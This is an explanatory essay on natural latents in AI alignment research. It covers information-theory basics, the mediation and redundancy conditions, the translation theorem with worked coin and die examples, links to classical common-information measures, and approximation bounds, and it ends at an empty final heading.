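# Natural latents and the reading of a model's learned concepts

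## The problem of translating between two world models

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), introduced a mathematical object called a natural latent to work out when one mind can be sure of finding its own concepts somewhere in another. Two minds can make the same predictions about everything they will observe and still divide up the world differently. This matters in practice for AI because training makes a neural network good at prediction without specifying what its internal variables should represent. Finding out what those variables stand for requires matching them to human concepts, and good predictions alone don't guarantee that a match exists.

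### Alice's die and Bob's network

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, pose the problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a toy example in which both agents model a long list of numbers. Alice models the numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob uses a large, complicated neural network. Whenever they try to set up a bet, their odds are roughly the same.

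Alice's account is a generative model: a probability distribution over what she can observe together with unobserved variables that explain it. The observables are the numbers, which split conveniently into the first hundred (X1) and the next hundred (X2). The unobserved variable, or latent, is the die's bias Λ, a list of six probabilities, one for each face. Her model has two stages. Draw a bias from some prior distribution, then roll the die two hundred times with that bias:

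P[X1, X2, Λ] = P[Λ] · P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Averaging over all possible biases gives Alice's predictions for the numbers themselves, and she and Bob only have to agree on these predictions. The 2025 paper requires both models to assign exactly the same probability to every possible pair of blocks. Alice and Bob may have learned from different sources and may disagree about anything other than X1 and X2.

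Bob's latents are the activations of his network, the numbers it computes between input and prediction. Nobody labelled them, and no single activation has to correspond to the bias of anything.

"Latent" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary statistics, where the stock example is something like intelligence. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a newcomer's guide to the programme, uses a ball to show that even things that seem directly observable are latents. A toddler receives a stream of colours, sounds and pressures, and her brain has to infer the ball from them. The general concept of a ball, which includes facts about bouncing and rolling, is even further removed from the data. In this sense, nearly every concept in a working world model is a latent, and a mind's ontology is the set of its latents and the relations among them.

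None of this requires brains or networks to run Bayes' rule literally. On the guide's reading, Wentworth claims only that a probabilistic model approximates the behaviour of capable agents well, whatever their underlying machinery. The guide also cautions that language models have learned mostly from human text rather than from the physical world, so the environment that shaped their latents differs from ours.

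### Measuring information in bits

The theory rests on four quantities from information theory, and one example illustrates all four. A bag holds two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time, and the other lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. X1 and X2 are the flips, and Λ is the identity of the coin.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

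Either coin may be the one flipped, so the first flip is equally likely to come up heads or tails, and its entropy is 1 bit.

Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, on average, after someone learns another variable:

H(X | Λ) = −Σ P(x, λ) log₂ P(x | λ)

An observer who knows which coin was flipped can predict the result fairly well. The remaining uncertainty, or conditional entropy, is about 0.47 bits. If it were zero, the coin would completely determine the result. Wentworth and Lorell use this test for whether one variable is a function of another, with a small value above zero meaning "approximately a function".

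Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount that one variable reveals about the other:

I(X; Λ) = H(X) − H(X | Λ)

In the example, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Mutual information is a much stricter measure of connection than correlation. If a number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances, its correlation with its own square is zero, although the number determines the square completely, and their mutual information is about 0.92 bits. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth's statement of research strategy, describes a security problem where this difference matters. Engineers design a device whose stray radio signal has zero correlation with its internal signals, but a clever adversary still extracts the secrets from higher-order statistics. If the engineers had designed for zero mutual information, there would have been nothing to extract. Wentworth wants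 definitions of concepts that are similarly robust when something optimises hard against them.

The last quantity, KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), measures how badly a distribution Q serves as a stand-in for the true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The two flips agree 82% of the time because they come from the same coin. In a model that leaves out the coin and treats them as independent fair flips, they agree only half the time, and the KL divergence of the model from the truth is about 0.32 bits. Computed in the other direction, the divergence is 0.38 bits. If the model includes the coin and treats the flips as independent given the coin, the divergence is zero. Wentworth and Lorell measure every approximation this way, as the number of bits by which a simplified structure diverges from the true distribution.

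### Equal predictions leave the inside open

Suppose Bob has never thought of a bag with two coins in it. In his model, the first flip is a fair toss and the second matches it with probability 0.82. He assigns the same probability as Alice to each of the four possible outcomes, but his model has no variable for which coin is being flipped. He predicts the second flip only from the result of the first, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin Alice has in mind. Even a researcher with perfect access to Bob's internals could not recover Alice's latent from them.

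This is a small example of a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and his 1975 paper on empirically equivalent systems of the world. Different models can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures. In episode 15 of AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes to interviewer Daniel Filan a system that encrypts all its inputs and decrypts all its outputs. Such a system can behave optimally even though its internals look like pure noise.

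People usually understand each other's words. A child who hears "apple" once or twice, with an apple in view, more or less learns what the word means. Wentworth argues in the interview that this ought to be impossible for a learner who starts with no idea of what a concept looks like. There are 1,024 possible pictures made of ten black-and-white pixels, and a rule for "contains an apple" must assign yes or no to each, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. One labelled example supplies at most one bit, so finding the right rule by brute force takes 1,024 examples. For an image of about a megabyte, Wentworth puts the number of examples at roughly two to the power of a million. Children need only one or two, so they must rule out nearly all the candidate rules before they hear the word.

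That much seems hard to dispute, but the argument does not settle where the short list of candidates comes from. It could come from the world, if apples are a distinct cluster in the data that any competent learner would find, or from the brain, since the child and the parent have nearly identical ones. Only the first explanation gives much hope that a neural network would learn the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell add evidence that does not depend on shared brains, including signs that separately trained networks converge on common representations, and they conclude that convergence is largely the default. They complain that it comes without a guarantee, because nobody can say in advance which concepts will carry over from one mind to another, or check that a particular one has.

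Wentworth concedes in the interview that optimal behaviour alone cannot explain the convergence, as the encryption example shows. He expects the explanation to lie in what else training and evolution favour, such as solutions that still work when the data change a little. This is a conjecture about learning. The encryption example also shows that the mathematical guarantees must rest on something other than good predictions.

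### Two aims of interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* divides this work into two kinds. The "conceptually easy" kind tries to reduce a network to a simpler circuit that computes the same thing, a goal that is easy to state but may take enormous labour. The "conceptually harder" kind tries to match something inside the network to something outside it, ideally a thing in the environment that people already have a concept for.

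Bob's network illustrates the difference. Suppose a researcher reduces it to a short program that keeps six running totals and turns them into odds for the next number. That is a success of the first kind, but recognising that the totals encode an estimate of how a die is weighted is a task of the second kind. This is easy for a die, but if a network models people, machines and institutions, a researcher could simplify its circuit and still be left with thousands of variables and no idea what they represent.

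Wentworth and Lorell think that most of the value for alignment lies in the second aim, because what people want from an AI system involves things like friends and trees, which are concepts in human world models, and can't be expressed directly in terms of weights or quantum fields. This aim is harder because both sides of the translation are unknown. Researchers must find which of the network's internal structures carry the meaning, and they also need a representation of the human concept that people will read correctly. Wentworth would like that representation to be mathematical, since engineers can rarely build anything robust on natural language. There might in principle be no faithful mapping between the two sides, but he and Lorell don't expect that. They think even today's fairly primitive techniques suggest that networks' ontologies are not totally alien.

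Wentworth's slogan for the network's side of the problem is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". Researchers tend to pick a unit that is simple to measure, such as a single neuron or a direction in activation space, and assume that it is the natural carrier of a concept. These units often turn out to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth takes this as a sign that the units were badly chosen, whereas many people conclude that the world is endlessly intricate and such mixtures are unavoidable. He compares it to representing a neural network as a decision tree, which would have to be absurdly large, mostly because trees are a poor choice of representation. He grants that a perfectly clean unit may not exist, and asks only for an approximation that still holds in unfamiliar conditions. It is a reasonable bet, but still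 a bet, that better units exist. Simplifying circuits and finding meaning in them are also less opposed in practice than they may seem, since a simpler circuit leaves fewer places to search for meaning.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many different minds learning about the same world converge on largely the same concepts. Wentworth's project post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three parts. The first, abstractability, is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much smaller than the system itself. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation. The second, human-compatibility, is that these short summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of other minds will learn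 them too. Wentworth treats the first two parts as empirical and the third as largely a matter for theorems. When he wrote the post, he thought the tools needed to test the hypothesis were still missing. He imagined an "abstraction thermometer", an instrument that anyone could point at an environment to get a list of its abstractions.

In a short summary, Wentworth limits the hypothesis to "most human concepts", and he does not expect every mind to have every natural concept. A prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, for example, has no use for a concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are well separated, so if two minds both have a concept close to snow, it is the same concept rather than one of many slightly different ones. This also explains how a child can learn a word from one example.

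Critics ask how the hypothesis could be falsified. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two hypothetical systems with identical goals and identical freedom to explore, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, hardly anybody would count that against the hypothesis, because the difference in input explains it. But every other failure to converge could be excused in a similar way. A reader of Wentworth's project post distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", on which short summaries work well, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", on which there is only one good set of them. The success of science supports the useful version. Alignment would benefit far more from the unique version, for which the evidence from humans is mixed. Another reader gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer by the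 changing position of a reference island that may not exist. Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding the navigators, despite having nearly the same brains and looking at the same sea.

Concepts that depend on the make-up of a particular mind are the most worrying case. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) suggests that love and humour may be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. If that is right, the hypothesis could hold for trees and temperature but fail for much of what people care about most.

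*Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner's summary and critique of Wentworth's agenda, separates the hypothesis that minds converge from his mathematical description of what they converge on. Either could be wrong even if the other is right. A theorem about natural latents establishes what follows if a latent meets certain conditions, so it would remain true even if few human concepts met them.

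Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on the agenda, and it names Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat among them. The field is small, so few outsiders have tested its results.

### From matching predictions to a usable concept

Wentworth describes his plan as a median path through many possible ones. The plan is to resolve the confusions about abstraction well enough to do interpretability that generalises, look through an AI's internal concepts for a good alignment target, and aim the system at it. The intermediate steps are scattered across several years of writing. This report reconstructs six steps from these plans and orders them by dependence, but Wentworth and Lorell don't give this list themselves.

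1. Matching predictions. A person and a network must agree about some pair of observables. The 2025 theorem assumes exact agreement, which no real network will deliver. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Natural Latents* remarked that a version for approximate agreement would be very powerful, since it would cover an Alice who is much smarter than Bob and squeezes more out of the same data.

2. Guaranteed translation. Alice needs conditions that she can check on her own latent and that ensure Bob's internals contain it, whatever they look like. The naturality conditions do this job. They require that the latent account for everything the two observables have in common, and that either observable alone be enough to work it out.

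3. Computation. Knowing that a shared variable exists is little use without a way to calculate it. Brute force would mean evaluating integrals over huge numbers of noise variables, so *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* puts practical algorithms first on its list of work.

4. Richer concepts. A die's bias is a single latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect cars, trees, rolling and orange-ness to take several latents each, with different conditions holding among them, and they plan to build such structures in a way that preserves the guarantee.

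5. Location in a network. Someone has to find the activations that carry the concept. *The Plan − 2025 Update* distinguishes a "territory-first" line of work, which asks what it is about physical systems that makes some summaries natural, from a "mind-first" line, which asks how learning burns such patterns into a network. Natural latents came out of the first. Wentworth calls the second much more wide open, and in 2025 he and Lorell moved their main effort from natural latents to the search for a next foothold.

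6. Use as a target. With the concept in hand, an engineer would write it into the part of the AI that steers its planning, a proposal that Wentworth calls "Retarget the Search". It presupposes that capable systems contain a general-purpose search process with a goal that someone can swap out. Wentworth allows that they may not, and thinks that the interpretability gained along the way would be worth having regardless.

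## The two conditions and the translation theorem

A natural latent satisfies two conditions, which Alice has to check on her own latent. Redundancy ensures that Bob's latents determine hers, however strange his are. Mediation ensures that her latent covers everything the two observables have in common.

### Mediation

A latent mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent of each other once Alice knows its value:

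P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Equivalently, I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is the number of bits X1 provides about X2 once Λ is known. It also equals the KL divergence of the mediated model from the true distribution, so it measures how far mediation fails. We write this error as ε_med.

Suppose Alice rolls her die 1,000 times and takes the first 500 rolls as X1 and the other 500 as X2. As long as she doesn't know the bias, a surplus of sixes in X1 makes a surplus in X2 more likely. If she knows the bias exactly, X1 can't improve her predictions of X2, so the bias is an exact mediator. A mediator must contain enough information to make X1 useless for predicting X2, but it can contain more. The bias together with yesterday's weather is therefore also an exact mediator, and so is the complete record of X1, since someone who has the record can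 learn nothing more from X1.

### Redundancy

A latent is redundant over X1 and X2 (a "redund") if each observable alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), so H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0

In the approximate version, both conditional entropies are at most a small number ε_red. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bike cut into small patches. Any one patch shows the bike's colour, so the colour is a redund. A constant is also a redund, though it carries no information. Redunds can contain too little information but never too much, and the reverse is true of mediators.

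The die's bias meets this condition only roughly. Either block of 500 rolls yields nearly the same estimate, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the bias as an approximate natural latent. Taken literally, though, the bias is a list of real numbers with infinitely many digits, and 500 rolls settle only the first digit or so of each, so H(Λ | X1) is infinite. To meet the condition, Alice has to use something coarser, such as the bias rounded to a few broad levels, but the rounding leaves some of the agreement between the two blocks unexplained. Even in this standard example, improving one condition makes the other somewhat worse.

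### Weak and strong redundancy

In their 2023 post *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy. It requires only that Alice can drop any one observable without losing information about the latent:

Weak: I(Λ; Xi | all the other observables) ≈ 0 for every i

Strong (2025): H(Λ | Xi) ≈ 0 for every i

If Alice treats each of her 1,000 rolls as a separate observable, the die's bias easily passes the weak test, because any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate as all 1,000. For a coin, which has only one unknown probability, the last flip adds less than a thousandth of a bit of information about its bias. But the die's bias fails the strong test badly, because a single roll reveals almost nothing about it.

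With only two observables, dropping one leaves the other, so the difference largely disappears. This is one reason to bundle the rolls into two blocks of 500. Bundling also tightens the guarantees, because the error bound in the general 2023 theorem grows with the number of observables.

The 2023 conditions were also looser in that they required only that X1 and X2 give the same information about the latent, which leaves room for irrelevant noise inside it. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a latent made up of a coin's bias and the rainfall in Honolulu on April 7, 2033. It satisfies the 2023 conditions, although nobody could work out the rainfall from the flips. Two natural latents in the 2023 sense can therefore agree on everything about the coin without either being a function of the other. The 2025 condition excludes the rainfall, because the flips would have to determine it.

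### When an exact natural latent exists

If a latent is exactly redundant, then f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. This equation is a deterministic constraint, and it defines a feature that has the same value whether it is computed from X1 or X2. If the latent also mediates, X1 and X2 are independent given the value of that feature. Conversely, any feature that can be computed from either observable and makes the two conditionally independent meets both conditions. So an exact natural latent exists if and only if the observables are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them.

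Imagine a dealer with a red-backed deck and a blue-backed deck, each made up of one ace and one king. She picks a deck at random, draws a card, puts it back and draws again from the same deck. The probabilities for the two draws are:

| First card \ second card | Red ace | Red king | Blue ace | Blue king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ace | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Red king | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue ace | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
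| Blue king | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Either card shows the colour of the deck, and the draws are independent given the colour, so the colour is a natural latent. Its entropy is 1 bit. The zeros in the table are essential because they divide it into blocks. The latent is the label of the block, and within each block one card gives no information about the other.

### Too little data, and a latent that is too precise

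Two flips of a coin of unknown bias have no such structure. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, two heads and two tails each have probability 1/3, and each mixed result has probability 1/6. For any exact redund, f1(heads) must equal both f2(heads) and f2(tails), because a first head can be followed by either. The same is true of f1(tails), so the redund is a constant and can't explain why the flips agree two times out of three. The bias fully explains the agreement, but two flips are too little data to determine the bias.

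The two flips share only about 0.08 bits of information. A constant latent therefore has no redundancy error and a small mediation error of 0.08 bits, even though it explains nothing about the flips. An error in bits is hard to interpret without comparing it to the total information the observables share.

More data can turn a poor natural latent into a good one. In the bag of two coins, a single flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it came from. If X1 and X2 are ten flips each, either block leaves only about 0.003 bits. The coin's identity still mediates exactly, so it is now a very good natural latent.

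A latent can also fail by being too precise. With 1,000 rolls on record, Alice might take the average frequency of each face as her latent instead of the bias. Exact frequencies give exact counts, and anyone who has the counts and 999 of the rolls can find the last roll by subtraction. Wentworth and Lorell point out that both conditions then fail. For 1,000 flips of a coin with every bias equally likely beforehand, the last flip adds about 0.72 bits to what the others reveal about the exact frequency, but less than a thousandth of a bit to what they reveal about the bias. Mediation fails because knowing the exact frequency, which should explain the dependence between two blocks of 500 flips, instead raises the information they share from about 3.4 bits to about 4.6, since each block's count then determines the other's.

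An estimate of the bias works as a natural latent if it is drawn at random from the range of biases that the rolls leave open. Its later digits are then noise, whereas those of the exact frequency encode individual rolls. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to involve this distinction.

### A mediator determines a redund

Wentworth and Lorell prove the central result, that a mediator Λ determines any redund Λ' over the same observables. In their 2023 post, they picture the mediator as a pipe between X1 and X2. Information can get from one to the other only through the pipe, and the redund is information present at both ends, so it must be in the pipe.

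In the exact case the proof takes one line:

H(Λ' | Λ) = I(Λ'; Λ' | Λ) = I(f1(X1); f2(X2) | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

The first equality holds because a variable's entropy is the information it shares with itself. Since Λ' equals both f1(X1) and f2(X2), we can replace one copy of Λ' with f1(X1) and the other with f2(X2). The inequality holds because, given Λ, functions of X1 and X2 can't share more information than X1 and X2 do, and mediation makes that amount zero. So someone who knows Λ has no uncertainty about Λ'.

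Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Suppose I(X1; X2 | Λ) is at most ε_med, and H(Λ' | X1) and H(Λ' | X2) are each at most ε_red. The bound then follows in four steps.

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ' into the part that X1 resolves and the part that it doesn't:

   H(Λ' | Λ) = I(Λ'; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ' | Λ, X1)

2. The unresolved part is small, because X1 almost determines Λ' and knowing Λ as well can only help:

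   H(Λ' | Λ, X1) ≤ H(Λ' | X1) ≤ ε_red

3. For the other part, add X2 alongside Λ', which can't reduce the information shared with X1, and apply the chain rule:

   I(Λ'; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(Λ', X2; X1 | Λ) = I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(Λ'; X1 | Λ, X2)

4. The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second can't exceed the uncertainty about Λ' that remains given X2:

   I(Λ'; X1 | Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ' | X2) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

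Adding the two parts gives

H(Λ' | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams instead of algebra. They start with a diagram with arrows from Λ to X1 and X2, then attach a copy of Λ' to each observable. Their Dangly Bit Lemma gives the error each addition introduces, which is the conditional entropy of Λ' given that observable. In the finished diagram, Λ stands between the two copies of Λ' and can make them independent only if it determines Λ'.

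The algebra requires no assumption about how Λ and Λ' are related beyond these three numbers. The 2023 theorem needed an extra assumption because it allowed noisy latents. Without that assumption, a bit of Λ' could be a scrambled combination of a bit of X and an unrelated random bit of Λ, and the picture of the pipe would no longer apply.

### A worked example with 2,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a numerical example. An agent named Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely.

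The observables are the two batches, the mediator Λ is the bias, and the candidate redund Λ' is the median of the first batch. Mediation holds exactly, so ε_med = 0. The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly determines that median too, because a coin that landed mostly heads in one long run will probably do so in the next. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the uncertainty that remains given the second batch by summing over all 1,001² pairs of head counts, and they get 0.058 bits.

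They check this figure with a rough calculation. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06. In that range the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit, so the average should be near 0.06 bits.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. They leave halving this bound as an exercise. The four steps above show how, because the factor of 2 comes from adding one redundancy error for each batch. The error for the first batch is zero here, so the bound falls to 0.058 bits. This is close to the uncertainty calculated directly from the bias, which is about 0.04 bits.

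The median is a redund but not a natural latent. Someone who knows only that the first batch came out mostly heads can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first batch's exact count of heads. The batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the median can account for at most one bit.

### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it from either side.

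Because the natural latent Λ is a redund, any other mediator Λ'' determines it, with an uncertainty of at most the mediation error of Λ'' plus twice the redundancy error of Λ. Every mediator therefore contains at least the information in Λ, and in this sense the natural latent is the smallest mediator.

The natural latent is a mediator, so it determines any other redund, such as Carol's median. This makes it the largest redund, containing everything that can be read from either observable alone.

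If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other. The two latents are isomorphic, meaning that they carry the same information, possibly under different labels. Alice may write "red" where Bob writes "7", but a fixed dictionary translates between them. If the latents are only approximately natural, translation in each direction leaves a bounded number of bits uncertain.

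*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* defines minimal mediators and maximal redunds without mentioning naturality. A minimal mediator is one that every other mediator approximately determines, and a maximal redund is one that approximately determines every other redund. Any two minimal mediators are then isomorphic, since each determines the other by definition. A minimal mediator has to be natural, because X1 and X2 are mediators and must both determine it. A maximal redund need not be natural, since for two flips of a coin the largest exact redund is the constant, which isn't a mediator.

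Wentworth and Lorell also use these properties to suggest why learners might converge on natural latents. A system that has to predict X2 from X1 through a narrow channel would benefit from keeping only the smallest mediator. Tracking information that is redundant across inputs would help a system whose conclusions must survive the loss of individual inputs. These pressures are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that training responds to them.

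### The Guaranteed Translatability theorem

The theorem about Alice and Bob now follows with little extra work. It has these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on the observables: P[X1, X2 | Alice's model] = P[X1, X2 | Bob's model].
- Alice's latent Λ^A mediates between X1 and X2 in her model.
- Bob's latent Λ^B, which may be a huge collection of variables, mediates between them in his.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λ^A is a function of Λ^B, whatever Λ^B is, if and only if Λ^A is a natural latent.

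For the "if" part, suppose Λ^A is natural. Then Λ^A = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1 in Alice's model. Bob assigns the same probabilities to X1 and X2, so the two functions always agree in his model too, even if he has never considered them. His own latent is a mediator, and a mediator determines any redund, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's.

For the "only if" part, suppose Alice has her guarantee. It must cover every Bob the assumptions allow, including one who uses X1 as his latent. The assumptions allow this Bob because X1 mediates between X1 and X2. Someone who already knows X1 can't learn anything more about it from X2. So Λ^A must be a function of X1. Another allowed Bob uses X2, so Λ^A must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

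The result changes little when the conditions hold only approximately. To guarantee at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent for every possible Bob, Alice needs both of her redundancy errors to be at most ε. Conversely, if her redundancy errors are ε_red, her uncertainty is at most Bob's mediation error plus 2ε_red.

The Bob who had never thought of a bag with two coins is an example of this worst-case choice, since his latent was X1. With ten flips in each block, the theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's coin to about 0.005 bits for any Bob whose latents mediate exactly. For a Bob who uses the raw record of X1, the uncertainty is 0.003 bits. He has no variable called "which coin", but a researcher could compute one from that record.

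### How much the theorem promises

The "if" part never uses the assumption that Alice's latent mediates, so redundancy alone is enough for translation. For example, Carol's median doesn't mediate between her two batches, but if Bob's latents do, they must nearly determine it. Wentworth and Lorell's claim that only natural latents guarantee translation therefore depends on restricting Alice to mediators at the outset. If her latent also mediates, Alice knows that it captures everything the observables share and that any other natural latent will be the same as hers.

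The "only if" part concerns the worst case. A Bob who stores all of X1 as his latent has memorised his data without compressing it, which is an odd way to model the world, but the guarantee has to cover him because the assumptions don't exclude him. If Bob instead thinks in terms of a bag with two coins, as Alice does, they can translate perfectly after a single flip, even though the coin's identity is nowhere near natural over two single flips. Similar training data or architectures could make many other concepts translatable too. So a network may still have a human concept that fails the redundancy test, but agreement about predictions can't by itself ensure that it does.

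Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this with the phrase "absent further constraints". A theorem that ruled out a Bob who memorises his inputs, for example by requiring his latents to be small, might well guarantee the translation of more concepts. That seems the obvious place to look for a stronger result, since networks that merely store their inputs are of little interest.

The assumption that Bob's latents mediate is reasonable for a whole layer of a network. If everything the network uses from X1 passes through the layer, and the network predicts X2 as well as X1 allows, then the layer mediates. There's no reason to expect the same of a single neuron. The theorem therefore places the concept somewhere in the layer as a whole but doesn't show how to find it.

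One latent can also be a function of another without being easy to compute from it. A reviewer of the 2023 post noted that an agent with plenty of computing power might replace its concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of types of trees. The catalogue determines whether something is a tree, so the theorem is satisfied, but anyone searching the agent's internals for "tree" would have to group the types themselves. The reviewer thought this was fine for communication but less so for interpretability.

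### The link to common information

Information theorists were asking what two variables have in common in the 1970s, and they arrived at two different answers. Peter Gács and János Körner looked for the largest thing that both variables determine. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* gives their definition of common information as

C_GK = max H(f(X1)), over functions f and g with f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1

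(*Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) writes X and Y for the two variables.) This is the entropy of the largest exact redund. Aaron Wyner looked instead for the simplest complete explanation of the dependence. As *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019) defines it,

C_W = min I(X1, X2; Λ), over latents Λ with I(X1; X2 | Λ) = 0

The Wyner common information, C_W, is the least information that an exact mediator can carry. Mutual information lies between the Gács–Körner common information, C_GK, and C_W, so C_GK ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C_W.

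The LessWrong post *two classical answers to what do two variables share* claims that an exact natural latent exists precisely when all three quantities are equal. Older papers support this. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) lists several equivalent conditions. One is that either kind of common information equals the mutual information. Another is that some variable satisfies three conditional independences, which are the exact naturality conditions of 2023 in different notation. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) likewise states that, for both notions, equality holds only when the two variables are independent given their common part. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves that equality requires the probability table to split into blocks, with the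 variables independent inside each block, as in the two-deck example.

So the exact existence condition is a rediscovery. Wang and colleagues were interested in it for cryptographic reasons, because it describes the distributions that two parties can sample together over an ordinary channel without either learning more about the other's result than their own reveals. With the two decks, they could agree openly on a colour and then each draw a card in private. Wentworth and Lorell's contribution is to turn the condition into a guarantee about the latents of two different agents, with an explicit bound on the error.

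Most pairs of variables don't meet the condition, and the three quantities can be far apart:

| Observables | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cards from one deck | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two flips of one coin from the bag | 0 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Two Gaussian measurements with correlation 0.9 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.12 |

In the second row, the coin's identity is the simplest exact mediator, and it carries more than twice as many bits as the flips share. The Gács–Körner common information is zero because every combination of heads and tails is possible, and it would also be zero for almost perfectly matched flips. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* takes a fair bit and an exact copy, then replaces the copy with a random bit 1% of the time. The mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.955, and the Gács–Körner common information falls from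 1 bit to 0.

Exact natural latents are therefore rare, so it is useful to ask how small the errors can be. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012), in *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, studied this under the name "region of tension". They plot each possible latent by its values of I(Λ; X1 | X2), I(Λ; X2 | X1) and I(X1; X2 | Λ). The last is the mediation error. The other two are a less strict form of redundancy error, which counts only what one observable would add to the other's information about the latent. All three are zero for an exact natural latent. Csirmaz notes that for variables with finitely many values the region is compact, so it includes its boundary. This means that if no latent makes all three zero, none can come arbitrarily close, and there is a fixed limit on how natural any latent can be for that pair of observables.

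A simple identity ties the three errors together. *approximate natural latents have exact prices* derives it from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(Λ; X1 | X2) + I(Λ; X2 | X1) = I(X1, X2; Λ) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ)

For an exact mediator, the last term is zero, so the redundancy errors add up to the information the latent carries minus the information the observables share. This difference can't be smaller than C_W − I(X1; X2). Wang and colleagues include this special case among their lemmas. For the coin in the bag, the difference is 0.74 − 0.32 = 0.42 bits, or 0.21 bits for each flip.

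The identity gives an odd result for a coin whose bias could be anything. The exact bias mediates perfectly between two equally long batches of flips, but each batch lacks about half a bit of information about the bias that the other could supply. Longer batches don't help, because adding the second batch always doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds about half a bit. The same reasoning gives about two and a half bits for a six-sided die, which has five free probabilities. The information that the batches share keeps growing with their length, so the exact bias becomes a better natural latent in the sense that its error shrinks relative to that shared information, though the error in bits doesn't change.

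## Approximation errors and how to compute a natural latent

Noise makes exact natural latents rare, so applying the translation theorem to real data means allowing for errors. Alice's latent may leave some of the dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained, each observable may leave some uncertainty about the latent, and Alice's predictions may differ slightly from Bob's. The theorem's bound of ε_med + 2ε_red covers the first two errors, in mediation and redundancy. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, and that assumption is much harder to relax.

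### How small the errors can get

For two Gaussian measurements with correlation ρ, *approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the whole trade-off between the errors. Suppose a latent leaves as much information unexplained as two Gaussian measurements with correlation r would share, so its mediation error is −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits. Measure redundancy error as what one observable adds to the other's information about the latent. The larger of the two redundancy errors is then at least

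½ log₂ [(1 + ρ) / (1 + r)]

With ρ = 0.8, the measurements share 0.74 bits. A latent that explains all of this has a redundancy error of at least 0.42 bits. If Alice allows 0.05 bits to go unexplained, the redundancy error can fall to 0.26 bits. The errors are equal at about 0.16 bits each, and no latent over these measurements can have all its errors below that.

As the correlation approaches 1, this floor rises to about 0.21 bits, but the shared information grows without limit. At a correlation of 0.999, the measurements share about 4.5 bits, so an error of a fifth of a bit matters much less.

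### Many observables or a few large chunks

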